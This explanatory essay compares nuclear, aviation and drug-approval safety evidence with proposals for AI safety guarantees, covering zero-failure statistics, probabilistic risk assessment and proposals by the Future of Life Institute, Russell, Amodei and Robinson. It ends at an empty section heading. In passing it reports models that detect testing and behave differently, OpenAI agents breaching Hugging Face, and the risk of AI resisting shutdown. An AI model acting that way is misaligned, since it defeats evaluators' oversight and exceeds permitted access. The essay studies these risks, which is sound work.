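# Nuclear, Aviation and Drug-Approval Precedents in Demands for AI Safety Guarantees

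## Kinds of safety evidence and the arithmetic of rare failures

Showing that a product is safe enough means producing evidence that it will cause harm no more often, and no more severely, than someone with authority will accept. In the United States, makers of nuclear reactors, airliners and medicines must do this before the product goes into service, and advocates of AI regulation often ask that AI developers do the same. Three federal agencies judge the evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may be sold and inspects the factories that make them.

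The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define it, so the regulator had to work out what the phrase meant. For two decades regulators licensed reactors without directly addressing "how safe is safe enough?", according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh. They made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required layers of protection against them, but they had no method for quantifying the remaining risk until a landmark study in 1975. The commissioners didn't tell their staff to treat the agency's safety goals as the definition of safe enough until 1990, according to an NRC (1998) document.

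Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, with uses ranging from answering questions to writing software. They learn their behaviour from data rather than being programmed line by line. Some kinds of safety evidence depend on knowing how the product works, but Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, described the techniques for explaining why such a model produces a given output as severely limited. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, set out the principle that AI would inherit from the older industries: the developer has to show that the risk is below an acceptable level, rather than the regulator having to show that it is above.

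### Four kinds of evidence

A formal proof is a deduction, often with a computer checking each step, that a mathematical model of a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. For example, the controller of the traffic lights at a crossroads has a handful of states, and a programmer can prove that no sequence of timer ticks and button presses leads to green in both directions. Watching the lights could not give the same certainty, because the proof covers every possible sequence.

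The proof covers every sequence in the model, but the model contains no failed bulbs, crossed wires or drivers who ignore a red light. If the programmer left the pedestrian signal out of the specification, the controller can be proved correct and still send cars at people on the crossing. Wasil and colleagues therefore divide the job of applying proof to AI into two steps, finding a statement that would be evidence of safety if true and then proving it. Finding the statement is easy for a crossroads, but for a system that holds conversations it may well be harder than proving it.

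Statistical evidence comes from counting outcomes in trials, tests or service. A car insurer that knows how many of its nineteen-year-old customers crashed last year has statistical evidence about nineteen-year-old drivers, and needs no theory of why they crash. A major advantage of counting is that the total includes accidents from causes nobody thought of. The drawback is that the insurer needs a large number of drivers or crashes.

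When an event is too rare to count, engineers use a modelled estimate, a failure probability calculated by combining the probabilities of component failures and other events. Suppose a traveller sets two alarm clocks, each of which fails one morning in 100. If the clocks fail independently, the chance that both fail on a given morning is one in 10,000. Nobody has observed that figure, and even one such morning would be expected only about every 27 years. If both clocks run off the same socket, a power cut stops both, so the real risk is at least the chance of a power cut. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent components. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance on aircraft systems, counts a set of failures as a single failure if nobody can show that they are independent.

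Process assurance is confidence in a product based on how people specified, built, reviewed and tested it, without a failure rate. Drug manufacturing is the most familiar example. A manufacturer may test 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, because tested tablets cannot go to patients, and FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* states that testing alone cannot ensure quality. The agency therefore also regulates how factories calibrate equipment, train staff, control the quality of raw materials and investigate problems. A drug from a factory that breaks these rules is legally "adulterated" even if there is nothing wrong with the tablets. Aviation uses a similar method called development assurance, which FAA guidance defines as planned and systematic work to establish that engineers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. In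 both cases the evidence is about how the product was made, and inferring from it that the product is good takes judgment.

### What a clean record can show

Many safety arguments start from a run of tests in which nothing went wrong. A short derivation shows exactly how much such a run establishes.

Suppose that each trial of a product fails with the same unknown probability p. The chance that one trial passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the failure probability at which a completely clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

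(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

The zero-failure bound is the highest failure probability still compatible, at 95% confidence, with having seen no failures. By the rule of three, it is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. After 300 trials without a failure the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. A claim ten times stronger needs ten times the trials, so a bound of one in a million needs 3 million trials without a failure. If a drug manufacturer tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million and finds no defects, the bound is about 3%. Some 60,000 tablets in the batch could still be bad, which helps explain why the FDA wants to inspect the factory.

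The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, but people readily mistake it for an estimate. 300 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of 0.9%, one in a billion, or zero. In drug safety, for example, regulatory guidance has companies use the 3/n bound to assign a frequency category to a side effect that never appeared in clinical trials and was reported only after the drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make the side effect look more common than it is.

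The number 3 applies at 95% confidence. It rises to 4.6 at 99% and falls to 2.3 at 90%, so a reader cannot interpret a bound without its confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the exact formula to control policies that a computer learned by trial and error, needed about 45 runs without a failure to certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. The same claim at 95% confidence requires 59. A single failure in 300 trials raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

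Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to tests in which evaluators try to provoke a model into harmful answers. Ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers at 95% confidence takes 299 harmless answers, so AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough. A perfect score on AdvBench also shifts the odds between a rate of one in 100 and one in 200 almost fourteenfold toward the lower rate. It hardly shifts the odds between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, because a perfect score is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. A clean benchmark result can therefore be strong evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones, which include most of the catastrophes that people worry about.

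One assumption behind this calculation is that the trials are independent, since it multiplies their probabilities together. Three hundred prompts made from ten questions in thirty wordings each provide evidence much closer to that of ten independent trials than 300. Kaur raises a version of this problem specific to AI. A model may infer that it is being tested and adopt one strategy for the whole test, in which case all of its answers follow from a single decision and further prompts add little evidence.

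The algebra also used the same p for every trial, which makes sense only if the trials are drawn from the conditions of later use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop testing. Testers keep a running upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a failure they have not seen before, and they release the system once the bound drops below a threshold. The guarantee holds for any distribution of inputs, provided that testers draw each input independently from that distribution, but it does not cover a different distribution of inputs from the public. The FDA has long faced the equivalent problem with patients. In *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), it asks companies to include, as far as possible, the very old, people with other diseases and people on other medicines, and it still expects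 some risks to emerge only when tens of thousands or millions take the drug.

The product also has to stay the same. Retraining a model or reformulating a tablet resets the count to zero, unless somebody can argue from other evidence that the change makes no difference. Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. For any trial with no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for them and how long they followed the patients.

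### Per reactor-year, per flight hour, per patient

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of exposure, and the three industries measure exposure differently. Nuclear engineers use the reactor-year, one reactor running for one year. Their usual measure is core-damage frequency, the estimated number of severe core-damage events per reactor-year. Aircraft engineers mostly use flight hours, though accident statistics are also given per flight and per departure. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because, in its view, time of exposure to risk "relates best to our lives". Under FAA guidance, engineers calculate the average probability of a failure per flight hour by dividing the number of times they predict it will occur over the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft are expected to fly. Because this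 is an average, the risk of a failure that can happen only on landing is still spread over the hours of cruising.

Drug regulators measure harm both as the share of patients who suffer an event and as the rate of events over the time patients are at risk, and the two can look very different on the same data. *Statistical Considerations for Premarketing Risk Assessment* (Levin and Soukup, 2024) gives the example of a trial that follows ten patients for up to six months, during which four suffer an event. The share of patients harmed is 40%. The patients spent a total of 46 months at risk, so the rate is four events per 46 months, or roughly one per person-year. Unlike a share, which cannot exceed 100%, a rate has no upper limit. It is also meaningless without its unit of time, and a share means little without the period it covers.

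The strength of the evidence from a trial with no observed harm also depends on how long people took the drug. For drugs intended for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, the FDA generally recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. If none of the 1,500 suffers a particular harm, the upper bound on its rate is one in 500. If the harm appears only after a year of treatment, only the 100 people treated that long could have shown it, and the bound is 3%.

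Comparing failure rates across industries without converting them to a common basis can rank them in the wrong order. A nuclear benchmark of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years equals about one per 90 million reactor-hours, since a year has 8,760 hours. The aviation figure of one in a billion per flight hour is therefore about eleven times stricter, not 100,000 times, as it appears before conversion. But the aviation figure applies to each type of failure separately. If a large aircraft has a hundred ways for its systems to cause a fatal accident, as the International Federation of Airworthiness assumes, the allowance for the whole aircraft is one in 10 million per hour, which is less strict than the nuclear benchmark. The events also differ in severity. The aviation figure covers catastrophic failure conditions, which the FAA defines as those that would kill more than one person,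 usually with the loss of the aircraft, while a reactor core can suffer severe damage inside a containment building that keeps the radiation in.

AI has no settled unit for measuring failure rates. One harmful answer per million prompts may sound reassuring to somebody who sends twenty prompts a day. At that rate, a service handling a billion prompts a day would produce a thousand harmful answers daily.

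### Limits, goals and calculated results

Safety figures also differ in whether they are limits, goals or calculated results. A limit is a value a product must not exceed if it is to stay in use. A goal is a level the regulator wants to reach, but missing it is not in itself a violation. A calculated result is an analyst's estimate for one design, and it carries all the uncertainty of the calculation.

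In 1980 the NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, proposed a scheme with both limits and goals. For delayed cancer deaths, they suggested a limit of ten for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, slightly more than a large reactor generates in a year, and a goal of fewer than two. A plant with a calculated result of five would have met the limit but missed the goal. The policy the NRC adopted in 1986 consisted of goals, which it said could not replace the agency's regulations or be the sole basis for a licensing decision. According to the NRC history, the advisers warned in 1987 of "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", but still thought that regulators would make better decisions with the numbers than without them.

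The FAA similarly treats its own figures as guidelines. Meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. Under FAA guidance, a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, but a calculated result up to three times the one-in-a-billion figure can still count as being on the order of one in a billion.

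## What advocates ask of AI and the figures they cite

Advocates who compare AI with reactors, aircraft or medicines make three different demands, sometimes in the same sentence. The first is approval before release, which would bar developers from offering a model to the public until a regulator agreed. The second is a numerical risk limit, which would require developers to show that the chance of a specified harm is below a stated figure. The third and most ambitious is a formal mathematical proof that the system can never do certain things.

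A government could require approval, a numerical risk limit or a proof of safety without requiring the others. Approval doesn't need a risk figure, as the early licensing of American reactors showed, and a company could calculate one that no regulator had asked for. The three also need different evidence. An examiner can refuse a licence on judgment alone, but a numerical limit requires counted outcomes or a model, and a proof requires a specification.

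### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) contains all three demands. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, wants governments to classify AI systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions with little human oversight. Generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for. Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

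A system with none of the properties falls into Tier 0 and faces no requirements. A system with one falls into Tier 1. The institute puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in Tier 1 because it outperforms any human at a single narrow job. It also puts GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, there because it would attempt almost any task, though it did many of them badly. Developers could train Tier 1 systems freely, but national authorities would audit them before deployment, with testers attacking each system from the outside and with access to its internals. The institute calls the result a "qualitative guarantee", which is stronger than what an audit usually provides. Testers who find no failures have some process assurance and perhaps an upper limit on how often the kinds of attack they tried would succeed.

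Tier 2 covers systems with two of the properties, such as OpenAI's o3, which the institute rated as general and intelligent but not autonomous. The developer would register with a national authority before training. Before deployment, it would submit an assessment "bounding the risk of major harm below authorized levels", which the authorities in every country of use would have to approve. The institute does not give a number for the authorised level or define major harm. The level chosen would greatly affect how much testing is needed. A few hundred trials without a failure could support a limit of one in 100, while a limit of one in 100 million would take 300 million.

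The institute places artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system strong in all three properties, in Tier 3. A national authority would have to approve the developer's safety and security plan before training began. Before deployment, the developer would submit a formal verification that the system meets its specifications, and the authorities would certify it. The specifications would cover cybersecurity, resistance to malicious use, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and controllability, including a proof that the system will never resist being turned off.

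Tier 4 depends only on computing power. The institute would prohibit any system that uses more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in training, or more than 10^20 per second in use, until an international agreement lifted the cap. A computer performing 10^20 operations per second would take about four months to reach 10^27.

The requirement for proof may already apply to the best current agents. o3 fell outside Tier 3 in early 2025 only because it lacked autonomy, and developers have since worked hard on agents that act on their own. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026. On the institute's definitions, the best current agents look strong in all three properties. If so, under the standards, developers would have to take them off the market until somebody proved that they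 could be controlled, and no developer has such a proof.

The institute presents all this as ordinary regulation, arguing that makers of everything from cars and medicines to sandwiches must already show that their products are safe. It supports the quantitative tier with two factual claims, neither of which is accurate as written. The first is that the United States allows a nuclear plant only if government-appointed experts approve a company study "quantifying the annual meltdown risk as less than one in a million". That figure is a hundred times stricter than the benchmark of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. The second is that the FDA approves only drugs "whose side effects are quantified below an acceptable level". The FDA weighs a drug's harms against its benefits.

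Even if both were accurate, they would support only Tier 2. The institute names no industry that has to prove mathematically that its product is controllable. The view that AI should meet the same standards as reactors and medicines is a reason to want quantified risk, but demanding proof requires a separate argument.

The institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, had already tried to supply one. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short conference talk, Tegmark (2023) argued that guardrails only try to prevent harm, which is not enough against a superintelligent adversary or a person armed with superintelligence. This is a serious objection to relying on failure rates. A rate describes how often a system fails on inputs drawn from some distribution, but an adversary doesn't choose inputs at random. If one prompt in a billion elicits instructions for causing a pandemic, an attacker who can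 search for that prompt has little reason to care how rare it is. A proof that covered every input would rule out any such prompt.

In Tegmark's plan, a person writes the specification, and a powerful AI system then writes the tool and a proof that the tool meets the specification. Nobody would have to trust the AI system, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python. Tegmark wanted harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, but a proof about software can't guarantee that unless the specification also describes the physical world correctly.

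Tegmark made a weaker demand, though, when he turned to law in the talk. He said that AGI without provable safety bounds should be illegal, then added "without quantitative safety bounds at least", and compared it with selling drugs without any bound on how many people will suffer bad side effects. Here too, he paired the drug comparison with quantitative bounds. Fourteen months later, the institute's standards put provable and quantitative bounds in separate tiers.

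### Russell's one in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has given risk figures in interviews and articles since 2023, though the figures vary. He was already comparing AI with an untested aircraft and complaining that sandwiches faced more regulation in 2023, when *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023) covered one of his public appearances.

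*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* is Damian Whitworth's December 2025 interview with Russell for *The Times*. A columnist heard him speak in Munich the following month and reported the talk in The New World's *Germansplaining*. Russell wrote about the subject in *The Guardian* in September 2026, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA summarised his article in *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026).

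| Account | Tolerable meltdown risk per year | Tolerable risk from AI | Comparison with the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitworth, December 2025 | One in 10 million | Extinction: one in 100 million to one in a billion | 100,000 to a million times too dangerous |
| The New World, January 2026 | One in a million | Extinction: one in 100 million | Too high by a factor of 10 million |
| InternetUA, September 2026 | Not mentioned | Loss of control: about one in 100 million per year | Some AI executives estimate one in ten or one in five |

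Russell's figure for the tolerable risk of a meltdown differs tenfold between the interview and the Munich talk, but his AI figure is one in 100 million in both. This suggests that he doesn't strictly derive the AI figure from the reactor figure. Reactor standards show that society already insists on very small probabilities for a disaster much less bad than extinction, so the tolerable probability of extinction must be smaller still. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much smaller.

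One way to set a tolerable extinction risk is to hold the expected number of deaths constant. Suppose a meltdown would kill 8,000 people. Extinction would kill about 8 billion, a million times as many, so a tolerable meltdown risk of one in 10 million would imply a tolerable extinction risk of one in 10 trillion. Russell's figure of one in 100 million per year is lenient by that standard. It amounts to 80 expected deaths annually among people now alive, not counting people who would have been born later.

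Russell's Munich talk may offer a better basis for the figure. According to The New World, he compared an extinction risk of one in 100 million to the risk from an asteroid. Humanity already faces some natural risk of extinction, and a technology that added no more than that would leave the total at the same order of magnitude. This argument does not depend on the meltdown figures or any other assumption about reactors.

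The comparisons with the present are less reliable, because the executives' estimates have no time period attached and refer to catastrophic harm to humanity, which need not mean extinction. Whitworth reports estimates of 25% from Amodei, 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai and 20% from Elon Musk. A risk of one in ten is 10 million times one in 100 million, but using that factor treats the one-in-ten chance as though it recurred every year. Spread evenly over twenty years, a 10% chance is roughly 0.5% per year, and the factor falls to about 500,000. The range in the *Times* interview, from 100,000 to a million, fits a present risk of one in 1,000 per year, or about 10% over a century. Russell's conclusion still holds after these corrections, because even the smallest factor leaves the risk 100,000 times too high.

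A bigger difficulty is that the executives' numbers are opinions. Nobody calculated them by counting outcomes or combining the failure probabilities of components, yet Russell compares them with the kind of limit that a regulator would normally compare with a calculated result. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, since the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is a fair point about forecasts, but it isn't an argument against demanding a limit. A reactor's risk also depends on how people build and run it, and engineers still estimate it for a particular design.

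The limit of one in 100 million applies to extinction in the *Times* interview, but to losing control of superintelligent systems in InternetUA's summary. The limit is stricter for loss of control, because people might lose control of a system and survive. Developers could not show that they met either version by counting failures, because the rule of three would require 300 million years of operation without one, so they would have to rely on a modelled estimate.

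In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, Russell said that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe and beneficial, but acknowledged that it is hard to define exactly what "safe" means for AI, while it is fairly easy for an aircraft. A probability limit is clear only if the event it covers is clearly defined, and it is much harder to tell whether humanity has lost control of an AI system that still does most of what people ask than whether an airliner has crashed.

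He also sometimes asks for certainty rather than a very small probability of failure. In the *Times* interview he compared a future with AI more powerful than humans to putting the whole world on a plane that will take off and never land. That plane would have to "work perfectly for ever", and nobody should board it without being absolutely sure that everyone had done their job. A record of past flights is of no use to him because this flight would never end. A limit of one in 100 million per year falls short of certainty, since it adds up to a one-in-10,000 chance of failure over 10,000 years.

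### Approval without a number

Amodei's proposal of June 2026 comes from inside the industry. He had previously backed transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, because he thought legislation written before the risks were clear might impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he argued that the risks had since become clear enough for binding rules, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. He thought the closest comparison was with cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies depend on and which can kill many people if badly designed or operated, and he chose the FAA as his model.

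Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model above a threshold of computing power. The testers might work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. They would look at four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable based on the tests. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

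Amodei's proposal sets no numerical risk limit. It refers to "high standards of safety" and "unacceptable risks" but leaves others to define them. It borrows the FAA's power to ground aircraft but omits the one-in-a-billion figure that FAA guidance attaches to catastrophic failures. Omitting a figure may be prudent, since a limit that nobody can measure against invites made-up calculations, but two honest regulators could then reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

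In the same essay, Amodei recognises that approval causes delays, and he wants drug regulators to become faster and less sceptical when assessing medicines invented with AI's help. He says drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, and attributes part of the delay to the assumption that new drugs often don't work and often aren't safe. He remains open to stricter rules on AI later, if the most powerful systems come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than airliners.

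In September, Amodei (2026) made a different request. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for developers to improve AI's capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. He compared this to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows drivers in dangerous conditions without stopping the race. According to InternetUA's summary of the plan, independent evaluators would work inside the AI companies, leading developers in democratic countries would adopt common standards, possibly backed by government regulation, and diplomats would try to bring authoritarian states into a wider agreement.

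Russell objected that this gets the order wrong. A new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He compared pacing to Boeing releasing a new airliner every year and hoping there would be enough time to finish testing it. In his view, the safety requirement can't depend on how much time a slowdown provides.

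The two positions are closer than they seem. Russell noticed that Amodei's letter also says that a model reaching a certain level of capability should have to be certified against safety criteria, which is close to what Russell himself wants. The positions differ if the extra time runs out before the safety work is done, because certification would still block the model's release, while pacing alone would only have delayed it by some months.

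Amodei's side has a stronger case than Russell's Boeing comparison suggests. Boeing knows which tests its aircraft must pass, but there is no agreed test for whether a superintelligent system will stay under control, and Russell himself finds "safe" hard to define for AI. Requiring a certificate no one yet knows how to issue amounts to a ban of unknown length. Russell accepts that consequence and says humanity has the right to stop the technology if it becomes unacceptably dangerous, whatever investors have already spent. Someone who thinks the danger is moderate, or that a ban wouldn't hold, has good reason to prefer a slowdown, though a slowdown of a few months would help little if the missing safety research takes ten years.

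By November Amodei had moved somewhat closer to Russell's position. The legislation he outlined in the second part of the essay would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so the figure he gives is a period of time rather than a probability.

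### Redundancy, culture and the bills in Congress

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he wants leading AI companies to operate as the aviation and nuclear industries do, with careful planning and redundant layers of protection, so that inevitable human errors don't lead to disaster.

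Robinson's main complaint was about how the companies work, though headlines such as *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) presented his essay as a demand for regulation. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the essay, reports that he wanted to look beyond particular rules or new laws to company culture. His request is closest to process assurance, and a company could adopt much of it now without a regulator, a risk figure or a proof.

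Robinson objects to OpenAI's trial-and-error approach, which the company calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Learning from failures in service works well while each failure does little harm. A reactor operator can't learn about meltdowns that way, and Robinson thinks AI is moving into the same position. His example was a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's own agents.

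OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson wants extra layers like these, but he also warned that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested and may behave differently afterwards. A model that can recognise a test might pass both the developer's evaluation and the outside tester's for that reason, which would be a common-cause failure of the two layers.

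Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI in the same month. But after a meeting at the White House, leading AI executives committed to internal controls and outside analysts in place of government rules, Japan Today reported, and President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as a "hoax".

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to the FAA and FDA approach, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act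 sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is closer to Amodei's pacing than to anything the FAA does with aircraft.

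## Nuclear reactors and the core-damage frequency

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down. The chain reaction stops within seconds, but the radioactive material it produced in the fuel keeps decaying, and an hour later a large reactor still gives off more than 30 megawatts of heat. Most plants need electric pumps to remove that heat. If cooling stops for long enough, the water around the fuel boils off, the metal tubes holding the fuel overheat and burst, and the fuel starts to melt. Engineers call this core damage. Core damage need not harm anyone outside the plant if the containment building holds.

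Engineers calculate the core-damage frequencies now in use because reactors have not run long enough to establish them by counting accidents. By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. All the world's power reactors together have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years.

### How the calculation works

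Probabilistic risk assessment begins with a list of initiating events, the disturbances that force a reactor to shut down and rely on its safety systems, such as a broken pipe, a fire in a cable room or a grid failure. Analysts then estimate how often each event occurs per year. They can count grid failures in operating records. The largest cooling pipes have never broken in a commercial reactor, so analysts estimate the frequency of those breaks using models of how metal cracks and expert judgement.

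Analysts then draw an event tree for each initiating event, a diagram that branches into success and failure at every system or human action that could stop the accident. Each path through the tree is a possible accident sequence ending in either safe shutdown or core damage. The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path. The plant's core-damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage, across all initiating events.

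The branch probabilities come from fault trees, which work backwards from a failure. An analyst writes "no power from the diesel generator" at the top and lists what could cause it. The engine may not start, it may start and then stop, or it may be out of service for maintenance. The analyst keeps dividing each cause into smaller ones until reaching parts, such as breakers and fuel pumps, whose failures have been counted across many plants. The calculation therefore starts from statistical evidence about parts and uses a model to combine it.

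The trees also include human error. Analysts estimate the chance that an operator skips a step or misreads an instrument, and adjust that estimate for stress, training and the time available. They have far less data on people under that kind of pressure than on pumps, so they rely heavily on simulator exercises and judgement.

Here is one sequence worked through with illustrative figures, which do not describe any real plant. Suppose the plant loses its outside power supply 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. Either of two diesel generators can run the cooling pumps, and each one fails 5% of the time when needed. If both fail, batteries keep some cooling going for a few hours, and in 10% of cases nobody restores power in time. Multiplying along the path gives

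0.03 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0000075 per year

which is one core-damage event in about 133,000 reactor-years.

That assumes the generators fail independently. In practice, one mechanic may have fitted the same wrong part to both, or both may burn fuel from the same contaminated delivery. Suppose that one in twenty generator failures has a common cause that disables both machines. The chance of a shared failure is then 5% of 5%, or 0.0025. Each generator still fails for its own reasons 4.75% of the time, so the chance of two separate failures is 0.0475 × 0.0475, or about 0.0023. Together they come to 0.0048, and the sequence becomes

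0.03 × 0.0048 × 0.10 = 0.000014 per year

or one in about 70,000. A cause behind only one failure in twenty has nearly doubled the frequency.

Common causes also limit how much extra equipment can reduce the calculated frequency. With three independent generators, it would fall twentyfold, to one in 2.7 million. If the common cause disables all three, the frequency falls only to about one in 128,000. A design with added backups can therefore look extremely safe on paper because its analysts assumed too little dependence between them.

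The worst common causes trigger the accident and disable the backups at the same time. At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut the power lines, and the tsunami that followed flooded the diesel generators and the equipment that distributed their power. Suppose the example plant faced a flood like that once in 1,000 years, and power could not be restored in time. The flood alone would add 0.001 per year to the core-damage frequency, seventy times as much as the sequence above.

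Since nobody knows the inputs exactly, analysts give each one a range. A computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the core-damage frequency, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results. If the share of generator failures with a common cause could be from 1% to 20%, the core-damage frequency in the example ranges from one in 113,000 to one in 29,000. The NRC's safety policy uses the mean of the spread, which a few high values can pull well above the median. The spread reflects uncertainty about the inputs but leaves out any accident sequence that nobody thought to include in the trees.

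A full assessment has three levels, as Guerra and Khlaaf explain in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Analysts first estimate how often core damage would occur, then how much radioactive material would escape the containment, and finally how many people would fall ill or die. Each level adds its own models' uncertainties to those of the previous level.

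### The 1975 study and the policy of 1986

In 1975, a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the landmark *Reactor Safety Study*. It analysed two American reactors in detail and estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, but the team found that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human mistakes contributed more to the risk because they happen much more often.

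The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites, and critics attacked both the comparison and the numbers behind it. The NRC asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the panel endorsed event trees and fault trees and wanted regulators to use them more. But it couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it said the error bounds were "greatly understated". In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. Guerra and Khlaaf list poor data on equipment reliability, earthquakes and ageing components among the study's gaps.

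Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The *Reactor Safety Study* had ranked this type of accident among the most probable. The accident revived interest in the study's method, which had identified a real weakness even though its overall risk figure was then in disrepute. It also showed how much that figure depended on people. Investigators found that operators had received inadequate information in the control room and that their training had not prepared them for such an accident.

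The presidential commission on the accident urged the NRC to state its safety philosophy more clearly. A trial policy in 1983 included a design objective of less than one large core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The final policy of 1986 replaced that number with goals for limiting the risk to people living nearby. Under these goals, nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual, and its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity.

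Two quantitative objectives support those goals. The risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living within a mile of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. The commissioners chose 0.1% because it seemed low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry. They added that a risk above this limit would not necessarily be significant.

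The policy leaves out sabotage, because the NRC had no basis for measuring its probability. The commissioners also never added a goal for land contamination, although NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown it to be a major harm to society. After Fukushima, the agency's advisory committee supported exploring changes to the regulatory framework, and the commissioners chose in 2013 to update the cost-benefit guidance.

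### From the goals to one in 10,000

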